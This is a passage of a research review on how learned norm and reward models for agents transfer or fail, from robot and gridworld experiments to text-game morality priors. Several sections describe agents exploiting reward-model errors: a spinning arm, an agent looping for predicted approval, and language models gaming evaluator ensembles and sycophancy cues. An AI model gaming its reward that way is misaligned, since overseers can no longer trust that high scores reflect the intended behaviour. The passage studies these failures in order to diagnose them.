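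The new method had the lowest violation rate in every test. All but one of the other methods broke the rule in more than 85.9% of test episodes, and the exception often got stuck at the starting point. The methods of Anwar and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues were among those that failed, which is expected because neither can express a rule about order.

Even the new method broke the rule in 63.3% of peg-insertion episodes, partly because a violation at a single time step counted against the whole episode. Cho and colleagues also point to their training method, which treats the constraint as an adjustable penalty and so lets the agent trade some compliance for reward. To test the learned rules separately from the policies, they took one learned formula from each of four tasks and looked only at runs that obeyed it completely. These runs broke the true rule 7.8% of the time on average,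 ranging from zero to 18.5% across tasks. The learned rules therefore transferred fairly well, and much of the failure came from policies that didn't follow them.

### Rewards that give guidance only near the demonstrations

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Fu and colleagues that other researchers have used to learn norms. The experiment itself involves task rewards and no norm. The method trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the paper shows that this reward can be nearly useless a short distance from where the demonstrator went.

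In the simplest task, four demonstrations led from different starting points to a goal in the middle of a plane. The adversarial reward was shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. BC-IRL instead trains an agent on the current reward, compares the agent's actions with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to bring them closer. Because the agent explores during training, the reward also has to guide it from places the demonstrator never visited. The resulting reward was bowl-shaped and improved steadily towards the goal from every direction.

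Szot and colleagues then trained new agents from new starting points. Agents trained with the BC-IRL reward ended at an average distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for those trained with the adversarial reward. With three times as much training, the agents with the adversarial reward reached 0.08. The adversarial reward peaked in roughly the right place but provided almost no guidance toward that peak. The usual measure of transfer evaluates the best possible policy for a learned reward, so it would miss most of this problem.

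They also used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides, where both methods succeeded at least 96% of the time. The tests used larger cubes. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on each learned reward, and for the original policies run unchanged.

| Side of the target cube | BC-IRL reward, new policy | Adversarial reward, new policy | BC-IRL, old policy | Adversarial, old policy |
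|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

In the largest cube, which has about 21 times the volume of the training cube, the BC-IRL reward produced a 76% success rate, more than twice that of the adversarial reward. The 76% is an average over only three training runs, which varied considerably. The adversarial reward did no better than the policy learned with it, at 34% against 38%. When Szot and colleagues excluded the training region from the test, the gap widened to 34% against 42%. Whether a reward transfers better than a policy, as is commonly expected, therefore depends on how the algorithm learns the reward.

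A norm reward with the same X shape would give about equally low scores to everything people had not demonstrated. In an unfamiliar room, it would not steer a robot trained on it toward a polite route over a rude one.

### Systems built for social norms

Markus Peschl worked on two systems that learned norms through adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and neither was tested outside its training environment. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021), a short student paper, describes the earlier one. Ten human demonstrations showed how to rescue workers who were wandering around a burning warehouse, represented as a grid. An agent whose primary goal was to spend time on a particular tile learned to rescue workers as well. Peschl evaluated it over 100 episodes in the same warehouse and called the results preliminary.

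MORAL, the later system, learned to save people in a small grid before returning to its fire extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues placed the people at random in each episode, so the agent met new states, but the kind of environment and the tasks stayed the same. They also used a larger grid, where the agent had to deliver packages. One set of demonstrations showed an agent helping people, another showed an agent cleaning tiles, and both agents avoided stepping on vases.

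They then trained an agent on the two learned rewards while a simulated adviser consistently preferred runs that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the adviser could only change the balance between two rewards that both discouraged breaking them. This resistance to bad advice is useful, but it is little evidence about whether the norm would hold in a new building.

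Peschl and colleagues found that training again on the finished rewards lowered performance, and they concluded that the rewards were "entangled with" the distribution of states that the original agent had visited. This suggests that the rewards would have worked poorly in a new building. Their experiments did not change the environment, so the rewards had apparently become less useful even where the system learned them.

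*SocialNav* (2025), a more recent paper on robots that move among people, tested a navigation model in environments absent from its training. The model scored 82.5 and 82.9 on two measures of social compliance, while a competing system, CityWalker, scored 36.1 and 36.6. It also reached its destination more often, by 38.3 percentage points. In the paper's example routes, SocialNav kept to sidewalks and marked walkways, while a comparison system often took shortcuts through restricted areas.

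This comparison is good evidence that socially acceptable behaviour can carry over to new places. It is weaker evidence about norm objectives, because it compares whole navigation systems that ran without further training, so it can't show whether a separate norm reward would have transferred. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward instead.

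### A learned model of a caregiver's approval

Children usually keep behaving as their caregivers taught them when the caregivers are out of the room, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner's trained behaviour fades when the reward stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) proposed in *Value Internalization* that a learner could build a model of the caregiver's approval and reward itself with the model's predictions once the caregiver is gone.

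Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a green square and three blocks, which changed places from one episode to the next. Each step forward cost 0.045 points, and a simulated caregiver gave 0.4 points whenever the agent reached the green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The agent's total reward was:

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i

R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's approval, and R_i is the approval that a neural network predicts from the state and action. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. The network learned from the rewards the agent had received. After the caregiver left, an agent without the network soon stopped going to the green square, since moving brought only penalties. An agent with the network continued to reach the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

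For the transfer test, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the agent and the approval model in grids with one block. The agent then trained for another 6,000 episodes in grids with five blocks, with rewards only from the model. They scored it by the approval a caregiver would have given in 100 new episodes. It did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning after the one-block stage (p < 0.05), so the model was clearly good enough to keep training the agent. It did not differ significantly from an agent that received real approval in the five-block grids (p = 0.32), though with ten training runs for each condition, the test could have missed a modest difference. The pattern was similar in a few hand-designed five-block layouts.

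Rong and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a model of approval may generalize sooner than a policy because predicting the reward for the next step is easier than getting a whole sequence of steps right. Predicting approval was especially easy in this experiment because extra blocks made the route to the green square harder to find but didn't change the caregiver's approval of reaching it.

The result depended on a well-trained model. In the original grids, each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut the model's squared error about tenfold. If that trend held, a model trained on a twelfth of the data would have several thousand times the error of one trained on all of it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained such a model, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached fewer goals. The model's predictions were inconsistent, and the agent had learned to move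 in loops that earned predicted approval without reaching the square. An agent that kept its old policy would have been less exposed to these errors, but further training on the faulty model led the agent to exploit them.

The approval in these grids was for reaching a goal, so it resembled a task reward. In another experiment, which came closer to a norm, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and the caregiver approved when that player arrived. The agent had to spend effort walking over and moving the boulder, and gained only approval. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. The agent with the approval model kept helping in new grids, while the one without it stopped. However, the new grids came from the same generator, so this experiment tested new states but not a new kind of layout.

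Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real caregiver would more naturally show approval when the agent moves the boulder than when the other player arrives. Their agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal and might keep moving them in grids where they blocked nobody.

### What the experimenters supplied

The strongest results in this section all rely on features chosen by the researchers that mean the same thing in both settings. Cho and colleagues gave features related to the hidden rule to every method they compared. In the navigation task, these included the distances to the nearest red, green and blue regions, so a rule written in terms of them applies to any arrangement of regions. For the peg, they measured positions relative to the hole, so a peg that sits correctly in the hole has the same coordinates at any tilt.

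In the previous section's clinic example, the demonstrator could have been avoiding either the blue floor or the patients. An engineer who gives the robot "distance to the nearest patient" as a feature and leaves out floor colour has chosen between these explanations before learning begins. If the engineer supplies only floor colour, the robot will learn the wrong rule however good the algorithm is. Qadri and colleagues similarly note that arguments that rewards transfer well often assume features that do not depend on how the body moves, whereas their own learner used raw positions and headings.

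A success under these conditions shows that an algorithm can find the right rule among those the shared features can express, separate it from the old task, and use it to train an agent in a new body or layout. This is a real achievement, since several competing methods failed with the same features. But a success does not show that the algorithm would have found suitable features by itself, so the success rates are probably optimistic for a robot that has to work from a camera. The failures are more informative, because a method that fails with the right features, either by forbidding too much or by producing a reward that stops guiding the agent, is unlikely to do better without them.

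In all these transfer experiments, the rule the demonstrator had followed also remained correct in the new setting. Anwar and colleagues justify moving constraints between agents with the example of a speed limit that applies to all vehicles. This assumption is reasonable for vehicles on one road, but a driver who crosses a border may meet a different limit. The experiments can test whether a learned norm carries over to a new body, task or layout, but testing a change of community requires a different kind of experiment, such as those in NormGym.

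## Failure experiments: undemonstrated states and misleading cues

Most researchers who ran transfer experiments in simulation wanted to show that a new method works, but others have looked for conditions under which a learned reward fails and worked out why. A reward may fail because the agent reaches states that no demonstrator visited, where the reward is untested. It may also fail because it depends on a cue that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data. Few of these experiments involve social norms, but norm rewards come from similar algorithms and data.

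### How an optimizer finds the errors

Suppose people show a care robot how to cross a common room, and all their routes go behind the chairs. A learning algorithm adjusts the norm reward until it scores these routes correctly. The reward also scores every other route, including one that squeezes between two residents who are talking. Some of those scores are too low and others too high, and the demonstrations contain nothing to correct them.

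The robot then trains on the reward by trying many routes and repeating the ones that score well. It tries a route once or twice and moves on if the score is too low, but returns more and more often if the score is too high. Training therefore draws the robot away from the demonstrated routes and towards places where the reward is too high.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose many routes are all equally polite, with a true worth of zero, and the norm reward scores each with an independent random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A route picked at random has an expected score of zero, which is correct. The best-scoring route does not:

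| Number of routes | Expected score of the best-scoring route | Its true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 |

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version for a language model that generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. For 100 responses and a variance of 1, this limit is 3.0, not far above the 2.5 in the table.

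So far the errors do no harm, because all the routes are equally polite. But errors are usually larger far from the demonstrations. Suppose 100 familiar routes have a true worth of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 100 unfamiliar routes have a true worth of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best familiar route will score about 0.25 and the best unfamiliar one about 1.5. The robot will almost always choose an unfamiliar route, although they are all worse. The agent that went round in loops was exploiting errors of this kind in an undertrained model of its caregiver's approval.

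Real errors are not independent, since similar routes tend to get similar scores, so 10,000 routes may amount to far fewer separate chances of a large error. But a learning agent moves step by step towards higher scores, so it can reach extreme errors that random sampling would rarely find.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with what matters but does not cause it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in rewards learned from comparisons, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their simulated tasks required an arm to reach a target, a robot to feed a person with a spoon, and another robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

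For each task, the researchers took a competent policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones, which produced 324 runs of varying quality. They compared all 52,326 pairs of runs, using the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a new agent on that reward for a million steps. They tested the learned reward on comparisons between 60 other runs, then measured how often the agent succeeded.

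| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing agents scored higher on the learned rewards than the competent ones, so poor training of the agents does not explain these failures. In the reaching task, the failing agent scored 45.0 on the learned reward and the competent agent scored 3.4. On the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

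In the recorded runs, good states had slightly higher joint speeds, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. This bonus hardly affected comparisons between those runs. But the failing arm folded itself up and spun, reaching joint speeds far higher than any in the recorded runs, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward. When Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant features from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically.

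Removing the misleading cue did not work for feeding, because the cue came from the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed as an input. Most runs approached the mouth from the front, so the spoon got closer by moving in one direction. The learned reward favoured movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and it kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head.

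Test accuracy did not reliably reveal these problems. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with less data and 98.5% accuracy. More data raised feeding success from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but made almost no difference to scratching. In another feeding test, where the reward model could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the agent spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth.

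Speed was only slightly correlated with success in the reaching task, unlike the cues in the blue floor and clinic examples, but it still came to dominate the agent's behavior once the agent trained on the reward. A norm reward could fail in the same way. If considerate staff tend to walk slowly, the reward may include a small bonus for slowness, and a robot can get the most of that bonus by standing still in a doorway.

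### The same fault in a policy

A policy can also learn the wrong cue even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

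The agent in CoinRun learned "go right" in place of "reach the coin", much as the feeding robot learned "move this way" in place of "reach the mouth". An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward it was trained on, so anyone who monitors that reward will notice, and more training in the new levels should correct the agent. The spinning arm, however, scored very well on its learned reward, so monitoring that reward would not reveal the error, and more training would reinforce the spinning. An agent trained on a learned norm reward can have both faults, because the learned reward can be wrong and the agent can also fail to pursue it in new environments.

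Later work suggests that a few unusual training levels are not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which following the misleading cue did not lead to the goal. With standard training, agents in two of the mazes kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

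Another experiment concentrated training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that follows the wrong cue does badly on levels where the cue doesn't lead to the goal, so this method finds those levels and repeats them. Agents trained with the strongest version learned the right goal in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goal from the cue. However, that version calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze. The method also requires a correct reward in the rare levels, where a learned norm reward is least reliable.

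### Learned reward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent reward models still pick up misleading cues. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often image-based reward models gave the higher score to the right behaviour.

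| Task | Original colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on one task | Swapped colours, trained on four tasks | Swapped colours, four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 5% means the model had learned the colour almost perfectly. Training on all four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the others. Most of the remaining errors disappeared when each comparison came with a reason, "the cube is larger". A language model converted the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour, and training then pushed the reward model to base the preference on differences along that direction.

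Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons had them. In a version that used measurements instead of images, they raised accuracy on the swapped picking task to 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without reasons. But a program generated all the preferences and reasons for the cubes, so every reason was true. People may give reasons that are incomplete or do not match their judgements.

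Reward models for text can fail in the same way. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to find the odd one out among five foods. If four of the five are always fruits during training, "not a fruit" works as well as the real rule. Models trained this way often did no better than chance on other categories. A model that also saw unlabelled examples from the new category learned the real rule.

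Researchers have had more success with known cues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. When the researchers added sycophantic phrases to some answers, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar kinds of data and 1.1 points on unfamiliar ones. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimization towards others. For example, flattery and length tend to occur together in language models' answers, and reward models also treat a confident tone as a sign of quality. Some cues are also partly legitimate, since a longer answer can be better if it contains more information.

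Standard benchmarks may miss cues that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a large pool of prompts for cases where two reward models disagree most, and has a judge decide which model is right. This method uncovered systematic failures, though it would miss an error that both models share.

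As of 2026, researchers can remove much of the effect of a misleading cue if they know what it is, if it varies in the training data, or if people explain their preferences. Otherwise, reward models still learn whatever cue fits the training data. This problem is probably harder to avoid with norms, because many things accompany considerate behaviour in any one place, including the furniture, uniforms and daily timetable.

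### Asking about states before the agent reaches them

A simple response to the first kind of failure is to penalize an agent for leaving the states in the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this, but the agent performed even worse because the penalty gave it something else to exploit. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead collected judgements about unfamiliar states before the agent reached them.

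Their program uses a model of how the environment works to compose hypothetical behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model learns from the labels, and the process repeats. The program composes four kinds of behaviour: some on which several copies of the reward model disagree, some with the highest predicted reward, some with the lowest, and some unlike anything the user has labelled. An optimizer would seek out the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so labelling it lets the user correct overestimates before an agent acts on them.

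In a navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started near the bottom left, but in the test it started at the top right, close to the trap. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the early reward model wrongly gave even higher scores to positions beyond it. The program therefore selected the top right corner for labelling, and a simulated user labelled it neutral. The final reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models were trained only on behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

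The test favoured the method because Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the trap in an area that ordinary training data would rarely cover and supplied the rules of movement. When the starting position did not change, the method did no better than training on ordinary data, and sometimes worse. The users were also simulated. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later applied the method with human feedback, and its agents learned with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires.

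For norms, people may also be unable to judge the hypothetical scene. A picture of a robot passing between two residents may not show that they are talking to each other. People would then give the wrong answer even though the query covered the right situation.

### Treating a reward as evidence about one setting

The user cannot label everything, so the agent also needs a way to act when the reward may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that engineers write a reward with particular environments in mind. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, but only as far as it affects behaviour in those environments. The probability that the true reward has weights w is

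P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the weights the engineer wrote, M̃ is the environment the engineer had in mind, and φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces there. β reflects how good the engineer is at writing rewards, P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and Z(w) corrects for rewards that would score any behaviour highly. If M̃ contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, so the weight on lava has no effect on w·φ̃ and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

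To act on this uncertainty, the robot samples plausible rewards and chooses the route that does best in the worst case. If the sampled weights for lava are 3, −2 and −40, it plans for −40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids of dirt and grass, then added lava to 5% of the squares. A robot that followed the written reward literally drove through lava when that was shorter, while the cautious robot avoided it. The method also worked, though less well, when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

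The same reasoning protects against misleading cues. In another test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but only one of them registered lava as the target. Training had not shown which sensor mattered to the engineer, so the robot went to a target that both recognized. In the clinic, a robot like this would avoid both blue floors and patients until it learned which of them mattered.

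This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. In a new care home, where almost everything is unfamiliar, such a robot might achieve very little. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about uncertain cases, which would combine their approach with hypothetical queries. Their method also assumes that the true reward is roughly a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, which may be false for a norm that depends on who arrived first.

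### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another way to detect unreliable scores is to train several reward models and check whether their scores agree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three language tasks and several model sizes, changing only the random seeds. Accuracy on familiar data was nearly the same across all 25. But on two of the tasks, pairs of models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

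An ensemble combines the scores of several models. Eisenstein and colleagues tested one rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average, among others, so a response loses points when its scores vary between models. This should help counter the selection effect, because a response that one model scores too high by accident will probably get lower scores from the others. Ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds.

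The ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because their members all shared some errors. Language models trained against the ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on mathematics problems with several evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

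Suppose five norm models score two routes. The polite route has a true worth of 1, and the models score it 1.5, 0.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The rude route has a true worth of 0, but all five models overrate it, with scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8. The average is 1.0 for the polite route and 2.0 for the rude one. Subtracting each route's standard deviation as a penalty for disagreement lowers these to 0.66 and 1.86. The penalty widens the rude route's lead from 1.0 to 1.2 because its scores vary less.

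In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. With J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Adding models shrinks the individual part of the average error but not the shared part, and disagreement among the models does not depend on the shared part. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, five models reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models can reduce it more than two independent ones would.

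Afrin and Shihab also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every model gives the rude route about 2, the scores are the same whether the route is really worth 2 or is worth 0 and they all overestimate it by the same amount. Norm models that learn from the same demonstrations are likely to share such errors. If colour is easier to detect than patients, all five models trained in the clinic may learn to avoid blue floors, and they will all rate walking among patients on a grey floor as acceptable.

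Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside information about true quality. One outside judge may not be enough to measure it, because random error in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the models share. Two judges can make it possible to tell these apart if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors. Reddy and colleagues' method provides a more direct check when it has a person judge the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, no matter how closely the models agree.

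## Text-game experiments with norm priors learned from broad data

A norm prior is trained on general text rather than on data from the clinic, so it is unlikely to share the clinic models' mistake about blue floors. It will make other mistakes, because nobody wrote the text with the agent's task in mind. Researchers have tested norm priors mainly in text games, where an agent reads a description of its surroundings and responds with a written command. A model trained on sentences can judge each command directly.

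### A classifier trained on a comic strip

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant* strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the two characters' names with pronouns and labelled each sentence by whose behaviour it described. After training on half the sentences, a classifier built on the language model BERT labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the task scored 81.8%, so the classifier may have learned some of the writers' habits as well as the norms.

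The researchers then used two other kinds of story: entries from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot ideas, and plot summaries from science fiction fan sites. They removed the overtly racist and misogynistic entries from *Plotto*. Five paid workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded sentences the workers disagreed on, which left 555 fairly clear cases from *Plotto* and 445 from the science fiction summaries. The table gives accuracy, with a correlation coefficient in brackets. XLNet is another language model of the same period.

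| Text | Always giving the commoner label | BERT, comic only | XLNet, comic only | BERT, retrained | XLNet, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.5% (0) | 74.1% (0.34) | 54.3% (0.31) | 83.8% (0.54) | 83.8% (0.55) |
| Science fiction | 63% (0) | 65.0% (0.38) | 73.1% (0.43) | 87.4% (0.75) | 83.9% (0.66) |

On *Plotto*, the BERT classifier was no more accurate than a program that gives every sentence the same label. Frazier and colleagues do not state how common each label was, but the shares can be calculated from their figures for accuracy, precision and recall. Such a program would have a correlation coefficient of 0, which means its answers are unrelated to the correct ones, while a model that answers everything correctly would have a coefficient of 1. BERT's coefficient fell from 0.82 on the comic to 0.34 on *Plotto*, so it kept some of what it had learned about norms but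 lost much of it.

XLNet's coefficient on *Plotto* is almost as high as BERT's, although XLNet looks close to guessing. It found 91.5% of the sentences with the rarer label but wrongly gave that label to about 58% of the others. Its scores contained information about norms, but the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable was in the wrong place. Choosing a better cutoff requires some labelled examples from the new setting.

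Retraining on labelled sentences from each collection raised accuracy to between 83.8% and 87.4%. Al Nahian and colleagues cite this paper for accuracies of 83% and 85% without retraining, but its best result without retraining is 74.1%. The higher figures are therefore not evidence that the prior transfers by itself.

### The comic-strip prior in three small games

Al Nahian and colleagues built three games to test whether the classifier could guide an agent. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can help teammates or annoy them. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can do this quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or take longer by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. Clerk World is the post office game, where the agent loses the reward for one of its forms each time it helps someone.

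The wording of a command could influence the classifier, so the researchers recruited 50 people to describe the actions in their own words. Each action had three descriptions, and the classifier read one at random. It produced two scores, L_norm for acceptable and L_non for unacceptable. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

Positive reward: R = R_task × L_norm

Mixed reward: R = R_task × (L_norm − L_non)

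Policy shaping: L′(a) = L(a) × (L_norm − L_non)

L(a) is the agent's own score for action a, which determines how likely the agent is to choose it. All three formulas use multiplication, whereas the usual norm reward is added to the task reward. An action that earns no task reward therefore earns no reward for being kind. This probably helps explain why agents with the positive and mixed rewards almost never helped anyone in the post office. The agent with policy shaping helped far more often and earned about 40% of the highest task score.

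Policy shaping has a different problem when L(a) is negative. Multiplying L(a) by a large positive number makes it more negative, so a favorable classification makes the action less likely. Adding the two terms would avoid this.

The prior worked most clearly in Superhero World. An agent trained only on the task learned to prefer the violent route, while agents with the positive and mixed rewards almost always took the peaceful one. The comic strip contains no bank robberies, so the prior had influenced behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. But the result depended on how the descriptions were worded, even though the game and the actions stayed the same. Al Nahian and colleagues trained separate agents with the mixed reward on each of the three sets of descriptions, and two learned to strongly prefer the peaceful actions. The third learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones because the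 classifier misjudged some of the descriptions in its set.

The classifier's average scores show how unreliable its judgements were:

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | +0.122 |
| Help someone in the post office | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
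| Walk south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier rated mocking people as slightly more acceptable than helping them, and walking south as less acceptable than beating an informant. The prior failed in unfamiliar settings and also in Playground World, which the researchers had designed to resemble the comic. There, the classifier rated annoying and interrupting teammates as acceptable.

Two of the agents in Playground World chose "normative" actions about 40% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the definition of "normative", taken literally, includes annoying a teammate. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if the task did not require it and it did not cause the agent to fail.

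### Jiminy Cricket and the gap to perfect labels

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* tested a norm prior in 25 Infocom adventure games from the 1980s. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and marked good and bad actions, rating their severity from 1 to 3. Theft is rated 2, for example, and murder 3. The games' points alone are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earn points on expert players' routes are immoral.

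The underlying agent, CALM, has two parts. A language model trained on transcripts of people playing other games suggests commands, and a second network learns a value Q(c, a) for each command a in context c. The prior, built on a language model called RoBERTa, adjusted the values as follows:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is the prior's immorality score, and the last term equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which was large enough to effectively ban actions scoring above the threshold. They also tried using the prior as an ordinary norm reward that subtracted 0.5 for each action it classified as immoral. They then replaced the prior's classifications with the games' own labels to test how each method would work with a perfect norm model.

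| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Prior as a reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Prior as a ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels as a reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels as a ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |

According to the text, the prior reduced immorality by 64% and improved behavior in 23 of the 25 games, but the paper's tables show a 39% reduction and improvements in 22 games. About half of the average reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Still, the agent behaved better with almost no loss of progress, although it rarely got far in any game.

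Perfect labels reduced immorality by 3.00 points, and the prior reduced it by 1.23, or 41% as much. Both used the same agent and banning method, so the remaining harm came mostly from errors in the prior.

The prior's only input was a sentence made from the word "I" and the command, with no description of the scene. "I take the lamp" might describe theft in a stranger's house or a harmless act in the player's own. The prior gave a randomly chosen immoral command from the games a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

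This gap is not entirely a failure of transfer, because the prior was also weak on its own kind of text. It answered only 63.4% of a difficult set of everyday moral questions correctly. The prior also depended on some data from the games, since the researchers used labelled game actions to set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of acceptable commands. This avoids the problem that XLNet had on *Plotto*, but it requires the kind of labels that a broad prior is meant to replace.

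The ban resulted in a tenth as much immorality as the reward penalty. Both used perfect labels, so the difference came from how the agent used them. An agent with a penalty has to try an action before it can learn to avoid it, and a penalty of 0.5 may be smaller than the reward for the action. But the paper points out that the penalty may have an advantage, because a reward can take account of an action's actual consequences.

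The labels are "perfect" only by the standard of the students, who judged actions without considering earlier events in the game. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments from the games, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers agreed with the students on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, and on the full label, including severity and who was affected, 24% of the time. A prior that labelled actions exactly as these workers did would therefore also fall short of the perfect score.

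### Changing which commands the agent considers

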